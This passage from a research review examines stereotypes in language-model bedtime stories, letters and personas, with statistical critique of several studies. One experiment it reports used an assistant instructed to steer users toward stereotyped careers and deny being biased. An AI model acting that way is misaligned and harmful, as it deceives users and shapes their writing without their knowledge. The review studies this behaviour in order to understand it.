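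Le Jeune and colleagues argue that an accurate pattern can still do harm. People with low incomes do have less education on average, but a model that keeps making poor characters uneducated may add to the stigma of poverty. But if a model gave poor characters as many degrees as rich ones, its stories would hide one of the reasons people are poor.

It matters here whether the models exaggerate, but lift can't be used to tell, because it depends on the mix of characters in the table, which the researchers chose. A third of the prompts that assign a gender are about non-binary people, far more than their share of any real population. In the invented example, the lift for women in administrative jobs is 2.5. Without the non-binary characters, 32 of 200 characters would have such jobs and the lift would fall to 1.9, even though the model's stories about women hadn't changed. Detecting exaggeration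 would require a comparison with real job statistics, like the one van der Linden and colleagues made for personas.

The models are hardest to defend where raters judged the associations harmful and saw little truth in them, as with the links between Jewishness and finance. A writer doesn't need that link to create a realistic banker, and it repeats one of the oldest antisemitic stereotypes.

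## Bedtime stories for a daughter or a son

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of bedtime stories from GPT-4o. When a Persian father asked for a story for his daughter, the model wrote "The Moon and the Little Star". When he asked for one for his son, it wrote "The Brave Little Sparrow". He said who the story was for but not who should be in it, whereas Le Jeune and colleagues assigned traits to the character.

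Muthukumarana and colleagues studied such requests in the most detail. Each prompt named the child's gender, one of 35 countries that the family came from, and one of 12 narrators, such as a mother, a grandfather or a family doctor. Sixteen models answered every prompt five times, which made 67,200 stories, or 62,873 after the researchers removed refusals and failed attempts. The models ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

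### Rates and matched contexts

The researchers counted words from three sets of published dictionaries. The first covers agentic and communal language. The second has separate high and low lists for sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness. The third contains the career and family words from the WEAT. The researchers excluded negated words, such as "brave" in "not brave".

For each category, they divided the rate in stories for sons by the rate in stories for daughters and took the logarithm:

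G = log(rate for sons / rate for daughters)

The log-rate ratio, G, is the natural log of the rate of a group of words in sons' stories divided by its rate in daughters' stories. Agentic words made up 34.88 of every 1,000 words for sons and 32.14 for daughters, so the ratio is 1.085 and G is 0.082. A positive G means that the words are more common in sons' stories. The percentage difference is 100 × (e^G − 1), here 8.5%.

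Pooling stories from all the models could create a false gap between daughters and sons, because the models use agentic words at different rates. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used 45.55 agentic words per 1,000 and GPT-OSS 20B used 16.88. Suppose both models used agentic words at the same rates for sons, but half of GPT-OSS's stories for sons failed. Gemma would then supply two thirds of the sons' stories and half of the daughters', and the pooled rate would be 15% higher for sons.

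Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore compared stories only within matched contexts, meaning the same model, country and narrator. They fitted a Poisson model, a standard model for counts:

log(expected count) = log(length) + α + θx

Here length is the number of words in the stories, α is a separate baseline for each context, and x is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons. The baseline accounts for whatever a context's stories have in common, such as Gemma's frequent use of agentic words. Moving from daughters to sons raises x by 2, so the adjusted G is 2θ. The adjustment made little difference because the design was balanced and most stories passed the filter. For agentic words, the adjusted G is also 0.082.

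The researchers assessed significance with a permutation test of the kind Mildenberger recommends, shuffling the labels "daughter" and "son" among whole stories within each context. They applied a Holm correction for the 12 categories they tested.

### Differences between sons' and daughters' stories

The first two columns of figures are rates per 1,000 words. The last column converts the difference into words in a 150-word story.

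| Category | Daughters | Sons | Adjusted change for sons | Words per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | +0.41 |
| Communal | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | −0.50 |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% | +0.47 |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | +0.41 |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% | −0.82 |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% | +0.08 |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | −0.03 |
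| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% | +0.003 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, and all except the one in morality fit the usual stereotypes. Words for low morality were also 19.0% more common in sons' stories, so those stories may contain more villains.

Career words were about twice as common in stories for sons, but the percentage difference is misleading because the words were so rare. The whole collection contained only 320 of them, about one for every 200 stories, and three models never used any. The list also has only eight entries, so a story about a baker or an astronaut probably adds nothing to the count. The result is therefore very weak evidence about the jobs that the stories show to children.

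To compare models, the researchers subtracted the communal G from the agentic G. The difference was 0.151, so the ratio of agentic to communal words was 16.3% higher for sons. The difference was positive for all 15 models that wrote enough usable stories, and significant for all but Mistral 7B. It was also positive in each of the five rounds of generation.

GPT-4.1 used about as many agentic words for sons as for daughters but fewer communal ones, while Gemma 3 12B used more agentic words for sons and about as many communal ones. Both patterns raise the ratio of agentic to communal words for sons. The largest shift was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the study, whose ratio was about 49% higher for sons than for daughters, so the pattern has not disappeared from recent models.

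The overall direction was also the same for every narrator and country, although some individual models reversed it for some countries. The agentic gap ranged from almost nothing for families from the Philippines to about 16% for families from Iran. The researchers didn't test whether the differences between countries were significant, so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

The narrator's gender made no clear difference to agentic or communal words overall, but it did affect the gap in sociable words between stories for sons and stories for daughters. Stories for sons contained 11% fewer sociable words when the narrator was a mother and 18% fewer when the narrator was a father.

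### What human readers noticed

Three readers compared 50 pairs of stories. The two stories in each pair had the same model, narrator and country. For each of five qualities, the readers scored which story emphasized it more, on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.80 for agency, warmth, ability and family, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

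Their scores often didn't match the word counts, though. The Spearman correlation was 0.67 for communal language but only 0.25 for agentic language, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and the last three could all be due to chance. A likely reason is that a story can show initiative through its plot, such as when a girl climbs down a well to rescue a goat, without using words from the agentic dictionary. Noise in the difference between two short stories also weakens the correlations, but it is a less likely explanation because it affects communal words too.

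The agentic half of the main result therefore describes the stories' vocabulary better than their characters' actions. The readers' scores could have helped to settle this, but Muthukumarana and colleagues report only how well those scores tracked the counts, not whether the readers found sons' stories more assertive on average. All three readers were young Sri Lankans with engineering backgrounds, and other readers might judge differently.

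The researchers gave the same task to a recent OpenAI model, which the paper calls "GPT Astra-6". Its agreement with the human readers was limited (weighted kappa between 0.18 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so it would be a poor substitute for them on this task.

### Protagonists and settings

Counts for a whole story combine the protagonist with the other characters, but Rooein and colleagues looked at the protagonist separately. They collected 5,531 English stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, using prompts such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Some prompts added the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion, and a third of them said "child" instead of "daughter" or "son".

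GPT-4o then listed the protagonist's attributes in each story. Two people did the same for 1,000 stories. Their lists matched each other (85%) somewhat better than they matched GPT-4o's (75%), as measured by the similarity of sentence embeddings.

Attributes related to appearance were 55.26% more common in stories for girls than in stories for boys. Physical attributes made up only 12.7% of all attributes, a much smaller share than mental and emotional ones. If the increase applies to that share, about 10% of the attributes would be physical in stories for boys and 15% in stories for girls. According to the abstract, the increase comes from describing the protagonist as a girl, but the prompts specified only the listener.

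The attributes most associated with daughters included "hair", "gentle" and "loving", and those for sons included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". In the full text of the stories, "flower", "garden" and "love" were associated with daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" with sons. These links are weak. The strongest, for "flower", is a correlation of 0.15, so the child's gender explains about 2% of the variation in whether a story mentions one.

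The settings differed too, and here the stories for a "child" provide a useful baseline.

| Setting | Daughter | Son | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magical or imaginary place | 20.4% | 15.0% | 17.9% |
| Mountains | 19.4% | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| Wealthy surroundings | 7.8% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

For magical places and mountains, the neutral stories fall halfway between those for daughters and those for sons. For wealth, they are almost the same as the stories for sons, so the son is the default and the daughter is the marked case on this measure. Rooein and colleagues trace the wealth in stories for Iranian and Egyptian parents to royal characters, so princesses may well explain the figure for daughters.

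A parent's ethnicity changed the stories far more than the child's gender did. For Middle Eastern parents, 76% of the stories took place in a desert, while for White parents, 74% took place somewhere magical. The word "desert" had a correlation of 0.87 with the parent being Middle Eastern. A parent would almost certainly notice the settings after a few requests but could easily overlook the gender differences.

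The results for religion are less reliable. In the table of settings, the figures for Hindu, Muslim and Christian parents are identical in every column to those for fathers, mothers and "parents" respectively. Stories without a stated religion seem to have been assigned one based on the parent's role, probably because of a coding error. This shouldn't affect the comparison between daughters and sons, because every prompt used one of the three words for the child.

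Rooein and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess from a story's text whether the prompt had said "daughter", "son" or "child". They first removed the words "girl", "boy" and "child". The classifier was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always guessing the most common answer. Some of this success may come from characters' names, which can indicate gender without any stereotype. Names such as Lily and Leo appear throughout the paper's word lists.

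### Eight languages

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. The prompts asked for a story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child and described the parent's role, nationality, religion and social class, giving 2,916 combinations. Three small models, Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, each wrote five stories per combination in each language, 349,920 in total.

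A larger Qwen model extracted adjectives describing the protagonist, words describing the setting, and cultural references. Two annotators checked 800 stories and found that the text at least partly supported 85.6% of the extracted attributes. They used translation tools for languages they didn't know. The check can't show how many attributes the model missed.

Ouyang and colleagues compared stories for boys and girls using the same kind of logarithm as Muthukumarana and colleagues. Both 8B models used communal adjectives more often in stories for girls in every language tested. In stories for boys, Llama 3.1 8B used more agentic adjectives, especially in Japanese and Spanish, while Qwen used more adjectives about intellect, especially in Arabic and Russian. In Qwen's stories, forests and rivers were more common settings for boys, and kitchens and gardens were more common for girls.

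The smallest model showed almost no difference on any of these dimensions. The researchers plausibly attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots rather than to better safety training.

They also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the adjectives for boys and girls differed overall. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was larger in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Qwen, it was about the same in both groups of languages. Grammar alone could produce part of the Llama result, because Spanish *generoso* and *generosa* (generous) count as different words unless someone merges them.

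The evidence for Swahili is the weakest. Only 49% of the stories passed an automatic check that they were in Swahili. For Llama 3.1 8B only 31% did, so the results leave out most of what that model wrote.

### The listener's gender inside a model

Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for the source of the differences inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Each of the model's 28 layers turns every word or part of a word in a prompt into a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers tested whether a simple program could use these numbers to distinguish prompts that mentioned a daughter from prompts that mentioned a son. At each of three layers, the program was right at least 99.75% of the time on countries left out of its training.

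That is unsurprising, since the prompt states the child's gender. It would matter more if the activations also helped predict how much the stories' wording would differ, but adding them did not clearly improve the predictions.

The next experiment tested whether the activation at the last position of a prompt controls the story's wording. The researchers recorded this activation for a prompt about a daughter and inserted it at the same position in the matching prompt about a son, then did the reverse. If the activation controls the wording, a story for a son should become more like one for a daughter. For comparison, they also made random changes of the same size, because any disturbance might alter a story.

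They tried this at three layers, in both directions, for agentic and communal words. None of the 12 comparisons with the random changes was significant after correction, and only four went in the expected direction. Without intervention, the model's stories for sons had 4.83 more agentic words and 8.99 fewer communal words per 1,000 than its stories for daughters. The confidence intervals for the swaps rule out a transfer of much more than half of the agentic gap or a fifth of the communal gap.

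However, the swap changed the activation at only one position in the prompt. The word for the child's gender was still in the prompt, and a language model can use earlier words each time it generates a new one. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that this single activation carries the stereotype, but the model may still use information about the child's gender from other positions. The researchers draw the same limited conclusion.

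### One story and many

The average gap of 0.41 agentic words per 150-word story is too small to show whether a particular story was written for a daughter or a son. If these words occurred independently of one another, a story for a son would contain more of them than a story for a daughter 49% of the time and fewer 39% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The same average gap could come from a slight change in every story or from about four extra agentic words in one story in ten.

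Over a year of nightly stories, a boy would hear about 1,910 agentic words and a girl about 1,760. The relative gap would still be 8.5%, as it was for a single story, but the boy's total becomes more likely to be higher as the number of stories grows. Under the same assumption, it would be higher about 99% of the time after a year.

Whether the effect on a child also grows is a separate question. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (2025) presents the usual argument that small effects can matter if they build up over time or reach many people. The classic example comes from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who calculated in 1985 that a baseball player's skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in whether he gets a hit on a single turn at bat, although skill makes a large difference over a season.

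Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, argue that this example is a poor guide to psychology. In simplified form, their argument compares two shares of the variation between people:

share on one occasion = M / (M + E + chance)

share in the long run = M / (M + E)

M is the variation due to the cause of interest, and E is the variation due to other lasting causes. Chance cancels out over many occasions. Abelson measured skill by the batting average, which is also the long-run outcome, so E is zero and the long-run share is 100%.

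Most psychological outcomes have many lasting causes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that bedtime stories account for 0.3% of the variation in how confident children feel on a given day, family and temperament for 30%, and chance for the rest. Over many days chance averages out, but the stories' share rises only to 0.3/30.3, or about 1%. It could fall if children get used to the stories and respond to them less, or if the effect varies from day to day.

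Small differences in the number of agentic words per story add up over the many stories a child hears. But a child's beliefs about what girls and boys can do also depend on parents, friends, school and other books, so word counts can't show how much the stories contribute. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* argues that anyone who claims a small effect accumulates should provide evidence for it, or at least reasoning that could be proved wrong. For bedtime stories, such evidence would require following children over time.

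## Whether the wording affects people

The studies of bedtime stories didn't involve any children, and most research on letters and personas also analyzes only the text. Evidence about effects on people comes mainly from experiments with readers of human-written letters, experiments with people who write with an AI assistant, and psychological research on positive stereotypes.

### Readers of reference letters

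If letters for women contain more communal words, this hurts their chances of being hired only if readers think less of applicants described that way. Madera, Hebl and Martin tested this in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009), using the same letters in which they had found the gender difference. They removed the names, changed every pronoun to a neutral form such as "he/she", and asked six psychology professors to imagine they were hiring an assistant professor. Each professor rated 100 letters that no one else rated and 25 that all six did. The professors rated applicants with more communal letters as less hireable.

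The professors couldn't see the applicants' gender, so prejudice against women doesn't explain their ratings. The communal words may not explain them either, because the researchers didn't vary the wording experimentally. A referee who has little to say about someone's research may write about her kindness instead, and readers may be responding to the missing research. Controlling for publications doesn't fully solve this, since referees know things about applicants that aren't on a CV. It is plausible that communal wording lowers ratings, but the study shows only that the two are correlated.

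The evidence is stronger for doubt raisers, such as hedges and faint praise. In *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2018), Madera, Hebl and colleagues sent 305 professors at American universities a one-page recommendation letter for a junior faculty post. The versions differed only in the applicant's gender and in one sentence about research. In the control version, the referee believed that the applicant would be a "solid independent researcher". In the others, the referee wrote that the applicant lacked the skills to be the best researcher the reader had ever seen, would become "better than average", might or might not have the potential to be among the best, or was an "avid skier". The professors rated the applicant's competence in research and teaching on seven-point scales. Some types of doubt raiser lowered the ratings for men and women alike.

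Since the rest of the letter stayed the same, the sentence must have caused the drop. But a referee's uncertainty is information, and readers aren't wrong to take it into account. The "words to avoid" that Kaplan and colleagues counted in ChatGPT's letters, such as "helpful", are much milder, and the experiment doesn't show that they do any damage.

The harm to women also depends on how much more often their letters contain doubt raisers. In the 624 real letters, those for women averaged 0.69 doubt raisers and those for men 0.55. If each one lowered a rating by half a point (an invented figure), the average woman would lose only 0.07 points more than the average man. The loss would fall mostly on a few people, though, because 13% of letters for women and 7% of letters for men had two or more doubt raisers.

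The effect of wording on people who read model-written letters is largely untested. Wan and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues analysed the text without asking anyone to choose between applicants. Mao and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether the differences they found would influence selection. Their ChatGPT-5 letters were about equally communal for Hannah and Eric, so communal wording could hardly have put Hannah at a disadvantage.

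However, equal letters wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of colour, describes an experiment in which 238 psychologists evaluated the same CV under either a man's or a woman's name. They made four times as many doubtful comments when the name was a woman's.

### People who write with an AI assistant

Many people use a model's text as a draft or a source of ideas. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a biased assistant changes what its users write. They gave each of 123 university students a short biography of a recent graduate and asked for a career plan of at least 200 words. Each of the four biographies included two agentic and two communal experiences and had a male and a female version.

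The students worked in a laboratory, where they couldn't use other AI tools. A third of them wrote without help, and the rest consulted one of two versions of Llama 3.3 at least three times. The researchers had told the neutral version not to suggest stereotypical jobs. They had told the biased version that men are naturally driven and women naturally supportive, and instructed it to suggest stereotypical jobs and deny being biased.

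They measured agentic language with Wan and Chang's sentence classifier. They also checked whether people of the graduate's gender hold more than 60% of the posts in the recommended job in the United States.

| Assistant | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Gap (points) | Jobs that fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 | 45% |
| Neutral | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 | 39% |
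| Biased | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 | 71% |

The students adopted some of the assistant's bias. Those who used the biased assistant recommended a job held mostly by women in 70% of their plans for women, compared with 15% for those who used the neutral one. Plans for women written with the biased assistant were also significantly less agentic than those written without an assistant (p = 0.037).

Hossain and colleagues also conclude that the biased assistant produced a significantly larger gap between men and women than no assistant did. Their published averages don't quite support this. The gap grew by 12.5 points, but with about 20 essays per group, a change that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the biased and neutral assistants is much stronger.

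The two measures also overlap, because a plan to become a social worker will contain more about helping people than a plan to become an engineer. Some of the job labels are odd. For example, the researchers counted "politician" as a woman's job because they classed it with managers of social and community services.

None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions, which isn't surprising, since each saw only one biography and couldn't know what the assistant would have suggested for the other gender. Hossain and colleagues take this lack of reports as a sign that students can internalize stereotypes without knowing it, but they didn't measure the students' beliefs about men and women. On average, the students said that the AI had influenced their writing quite a bit, so many may have used its ideas just to finish the task.

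The assistant was also far more biased than an ordinary chatbot. When it wrote career plans by itself, the gap in agentic sentences was 34 points, compared with the 2.3 points that the same classifier found in the earlier model-written letters based on biographies. The experiment therefore shows that strong bias can pass from an assistant into its users' text. Weaker bias plausibly does so too, but no group used an assistant without instructions about gender, which is the kind most people use.

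#### Suggestions for the next word

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied a more limited kind of help, the three suggested words above a phone's keyboard. They asked 414 people to continue seven short stories on their phones, 340 with suggestions and 74 without. For each story, the model's suggestions either followed a stereotype or contradicted it, such as "he" or "she" for a doctor.

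The table shows how many characters had the stereotypical gender for every character of the other gender. For the two weddings, "stereotypical" means the partner is of the opposite sex.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
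| Joe's partner | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's partner | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Stereotypical suggestions did not significantly affect the gender people gave any of these characters. Anti-stereotypical suggestions did for every character except Joe's partner, but even then the stereotypical gender remained more common. People also rejected suggestions that would have made the president or the detective's partner a woman more often than suggestions that would have made the character a man.

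The ratios exaggerate the effect that the stereotypical suggestions might have had. The published figures imply that 3 of 74 people wrote about a woman president without suggestions, and 3 of 176 did when the model suggested a man. Since so few stories had a woman president to begin with, suggesting a man could hardly make them more stereotyped. When the model suggested a woman, 24 of 162 people wrote about one.

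The model's suggestions had less influence on character traits. When it suggested a threatening president, only 8 of 162 stories had one. People with only elementary English replaced the model's suggestions less often than other writers.

#### A study that found no transfer

Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, had 231 students review business plans in German. The researchers recruited 179 of them online. Of these, 139 could accept whole sentences from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and 40 wrote without help. The other 52 were a classroom group who got advice from a simpler program.

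The researchers gave each word a score based on how often it appeared near male and female words:

bias(w) = log[P(w | male words) / P(w | female words)]

Here P(w | male words) is the share of *w* among all words near male words, and P(w | female words) is the same share for words near female words. The researchers then averaged the scores for each review. The averages were close to zero in every group, and the groups recruited online did not differ significantly from one another.

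This is weak evidence that bias doesn't transfer, because the suggestions contained no measurable bias. The business plan was about ski instruction, which gave the students little reason to write about men and women. Averaging can also hide a stereotype. If "leader" leans towards men and "warm" leans equally towards women, the two scores cancel out. With 40 to 50 reviews per group, the study could also have missed effects smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

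#### Why the results differ

The three studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of suggestions. Those in Wambsganss and colleagues' study weren't biased, those in Hossain and colleagues' study were extremely biased, and the stereotypical ones in Baumler and Daumé's study mostly matched what people were going to write anyway. The form of the help probably matters too. A phone keyboard offers one word at a time, while a chatbot can propose a career and give reasons for it. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

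No one has tested whether any of these effects last after the writing is finished for gender stereotypes. Research on other subjects is mixed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues, usually without their noticing. Baumler and Daumé cite an experiment on bids for rental housing in which a biased AI led people to treat Black hosts less fairly, but the effect disappeared once the AI stopped advising people. They also note that stereotypes are generally harder to change than opinions.

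### People who are the subject of positive stereotypes

Most of the evidence that positive stereotypes do harm concerns what people say and believe, not what models write. In a 2015 review, *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful*, Alexander Czopp, Aaron Kay and Sapna Cheryan argue that such stereotypes can make people feel reduced to their group, pressure them to live up to the stereotype, and help justify inequality. People are also less likely to object to these stereotypes because they sound like praise.

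Experiments support parts of this argument. In 2013, John Oliver Siy and Cheryan had Asian Americans and women hear a stranger praise their group with a stereotype, such as that Asians are good at maths or that women are nurturing. Participants who heard the praise felt worse and liked the stranger less than those who heard no stereotype, largely because they felt lumped together with the rest of their group. The effect depended on culture and was clearest among people who wanted others to see them as individuals.

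Positive stereotypes can also change how other people see a group. Kay and colleagues (2013) exposed some participants to the claim that Black people are superior athletes. These participants believed more strongly that group differences are biological, and were more likely to apply negative stereotypes to Black people, than participants who encountered a negative stereotype or none.

These experiments show that a single positive stereotype can have immediate effects, but the stereotypes were explicit statements about a whole group. A persona written by a model describes one imaginary person, and a reader may not connect her traits with her group. Many such portraits would plausibly have a similar effect, but the main persona studies didn't test this. Researchers could test it with Kay and colleagues' design by having one group read GPT-4's portraits of resilient Black women and another read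 the same portraits with that theme removed.

Research on the Strong Black Woman ideal, the stereotype closest to those portraits, concerns a different kind of exposure. Researchers mostly ask Black women how much they feel they must be strong, hide their emotions and put others first, then compare the answers with the women's health. Roxanne Donovan and Lindsey West (2015), for example, found that stress was more closely linked to symptoms of depression among Black college students who accepted the ideal at least moderately than among those who didn't.

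Such surveys show a link but not its cause, because women who face more hardship may have more need to see themselves as strong. Different parts of the ideal may also have different effects. Amani Allen and colleagues (2019) studied racial discrimination and physical signs of chronic stress among African American women. Feeling obliged to appear strong and to suppress emotions seemed to protect women against the effects of discrimination, while an intense drive to succeed and a sense of duty to help others seemed to worsen those effects. Counting uses of "resilient" in personas can't distinguish between these parts.

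## Possible causes and attempted remedies

A description of a person that is favourable in tone but stereotyped in content could come from the model's pretraining, its later training, or the wording of the request. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer requests. Developers then train it on example answers and, in preference training, on judgements about which of several answers is better.

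### Training text, rating rules and prompts

The simplest explanation is that people write this way and models copy them. Cheng and colleagues cite research from 2001 that found ethnic stereotypes had become more frequent but less negative. They also note that in recent decades people have increasingly presented resilience as an answer to poverty and inequality. A model could therefore learn from pretraining alone to call Black women resilient.

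The similarity between models also suggests a common source. Le Jeune and colleagues counted each model's harmful associations in each of ten languages. The totals ranged from 67 for GPT-5 Nano to 304 for Grok 4, but no model's distribution across the languages differed significantly from the average. Either similar training text or similar rules for preference training would explain this.

The GPT personas contained none of the hostile words on the list of stereotypes about Black people. Preference training is a more likely reason than training text, since such words are common enough on the web. In the rating rules that OpenAI published in 2022, the criterion closest to stereotyping was "Denigrates a protected class". Calling someone "resilient" doesn't denigrate them, so a rater who followed the rules would have had no reason to object. But Cheng and colleagues point out that those rules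 were published for different models from the ones they tested. They draw no conclusion about the cause because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it reduces bias.

The wording of the prompt may also be a cause. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that less direct wording led to fewer stereotyped words. However, it also found that self-descriptions by nonbinary personas were significantly less varied than others, while those by male personas were among the most varied. Self-descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also varied less than those by other ethnic groups. This suggests that naming a group is not enough to produce a cliché, since men's self-descriptions would then have been less varied too. Stereotypes also appear when the prompt names no group. For example, Gemini almost always made housekeepers Hispanic.

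These explanations are compatible. Pretraining may supply both flattering and hostile stereotypes, preference training may remove the hostile ones, and the prompt may determine how often the rest appear.

### Models before and after preference training

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving a model the same persona prompts, with and without a group label, before and after preference training.

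- If the flattering stereotypes come from training text, "resilient" should already distinguish Black women in the base model's personas.
- If preference training only filters out insults, hostile words should become rarer while "resilient" stays about as common. If raters actually reward the cliché, "resilient" should become more common.
- If the prompt is the main cause, removing the label should remove most of the difference in both versions.

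The experiment is difficult in practice because a base model given the prompt "Describe an Asian woman" may continue with a list of similar exercises instead of a description. Researchers would need a prompt that works for both versions, such as the opening sentence of a description.

No published experiment seems to have compared personas, letters or stories written by models before and after post-training, but several studies have made this comparison with other tasks. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how a persona changes the answers that several families of models, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo, give to questions. Post-training made some persona effects larger and others smaller, but generally did not change their direction. This suggests that models learn much of what they associate with a persona during pretraining. The finding may not apply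 to portraits of people, however, because answering a survey-style question is a very different task.

Other studies compare explicit and implicit bias. Researchers measure explicit bias by asking a model whether it agrees with a stereotype, and implicit bias through word associations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two small Llama 3.2 models through successive steps of training. Explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed about the same.

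This fits earlier results for finished models. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested models' reactions to African American English, and Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted a word-association test from psychology. Both found stereotypes in models that seemed unbiased when asked directly. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites work in which larger models showed less explicit but more implicit bias.

#### A case where bias seemed to increase

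Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Aligned but Blind* that training can make implicit bias worse. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the trained version. They used an explicit prompt to ask how far the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", and an implicit prompt to have it match the words itself. Other prompts replaced the weapons with negative traits or words about guilt.

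| Test | Unbiased result | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The results for the trained model depended on what "black" meant. When the prompt specified that the words were colours, the model chose the stereotypical match 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without any clarification. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it did so 38.5% of the time, so it linked the negative words more often with the White names.

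Sun and colleagues argue that the trained model doesn't represent "black" as a racial term in an ambiguous prompt, so its training against racism doesn't take effect. They found support for this in a smaller Llama model, where replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a prompt about race reduced the share of stereotypical matches from 97.3% to 71.2%.

But if the model treats "black" as a colour, its answers may not show racial bias. English links the colour with bad things in phrases like "black magic", and revolvers are often black. The base model's scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that can't do the task and answers at random would score about 50% on both tests. Part of the increase from 64% to 91% may only mean that the trained model answers more consistently.

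The mechanism also can't explain the personas. When asked to describe a Black woman, GPT-4 still called her resilient, even though "Black" clearly referred to race. Making a model more aware of race, as Sun and colleagues propose, might reduce bias in ambiguous prompts but seems unlikely to help with the personas.

#### Free text

The evidence on free text comes mainly from OpenAI, which tested whether ChatGPT's responses changed with the user's name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, the company reports that reinforcement learning, a training method commonly used to teach models preferences, helped reduce bias to at most 0.2%. Creative tasks showed the most bias. In one example, an earlier ChatGPT answered the message "44:4" with a reference to the Bible and infants for Melissa, but to chromosomes and genetic algorithms for Anthony.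 The newer o1-mini treated the message as a division problem for both.

This suggests that further training can reduce stereotypes in free text as well as in answers to direct questions. But OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the name belonged to the user, not to a person the model was describing. A count of biased responses can also miss small differences in wording that add up over thousands of texts, like those in the bedtime stories.

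Together, the studies make it likely that many of the associations come from training text and that later training mainly suppresses their open expression. They don't show whether preference training has no effect on the flattering clichés or makes them more common. Researchers could test this with OLMo and Tülu, two model families with versions available from several stages of training.

### Replacing negative words with positive ones

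If raters object only to insults, a model can satisfy them by replacing each insult with a compliment. In an invented example, a model calls 30 of 100 Black women and 5 of 100 White women "angry". If it calls the same women "resilient" instead, a program that measures tone will show a large improvement. But the odds ratio will still be about 8, and readers will still see the same trait repeatedly in portraits of Black women.

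Some compliments imply a comparison. Cheng and colleagues argue that "petite" and "curvy" make sense only in relation to a norm, which in these portraits is White. Words that counter a stereotype, such as "independent" for women, have a similar drawback if the model uses them for only one group.

To remove the pattern, a model would have to use a trait about equally often for each group, or base the trait on information about the individual. Developers could check for equal use only by comparing large sets of responses.

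### Instructions in the prompt

Users can tell a model not to stereotype, even though they can't retrain it. Le Jeune and colleagues tested this by running 3,555 story prompts on all 23 models with three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention fairness, the second asked for "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and the third told the model to make sure the story was unbiased and didn't "propagate or rely on stereotypes".

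| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
| Don't use stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Asking for fairness made no measurable difference. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the total number of associations by 17%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of harmful associations fell by 14%, but the evidence for this is weaker, with a one-sided p-value of 0.039, or 0.118 after a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons.

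The share of associations that were harmful hardly changed, at 24% without instructions and 25% when the prompt forbade stereotypes. The instruction seems to have made the characters somewhat less predictable in general, rather than reducing harmful associations in particular. Of the 94 harmful associations found without instructions, 64 remained, and 17 new ones appeared. These counts don't measure strength, so the instruction may have weakened some of the associations that remained.

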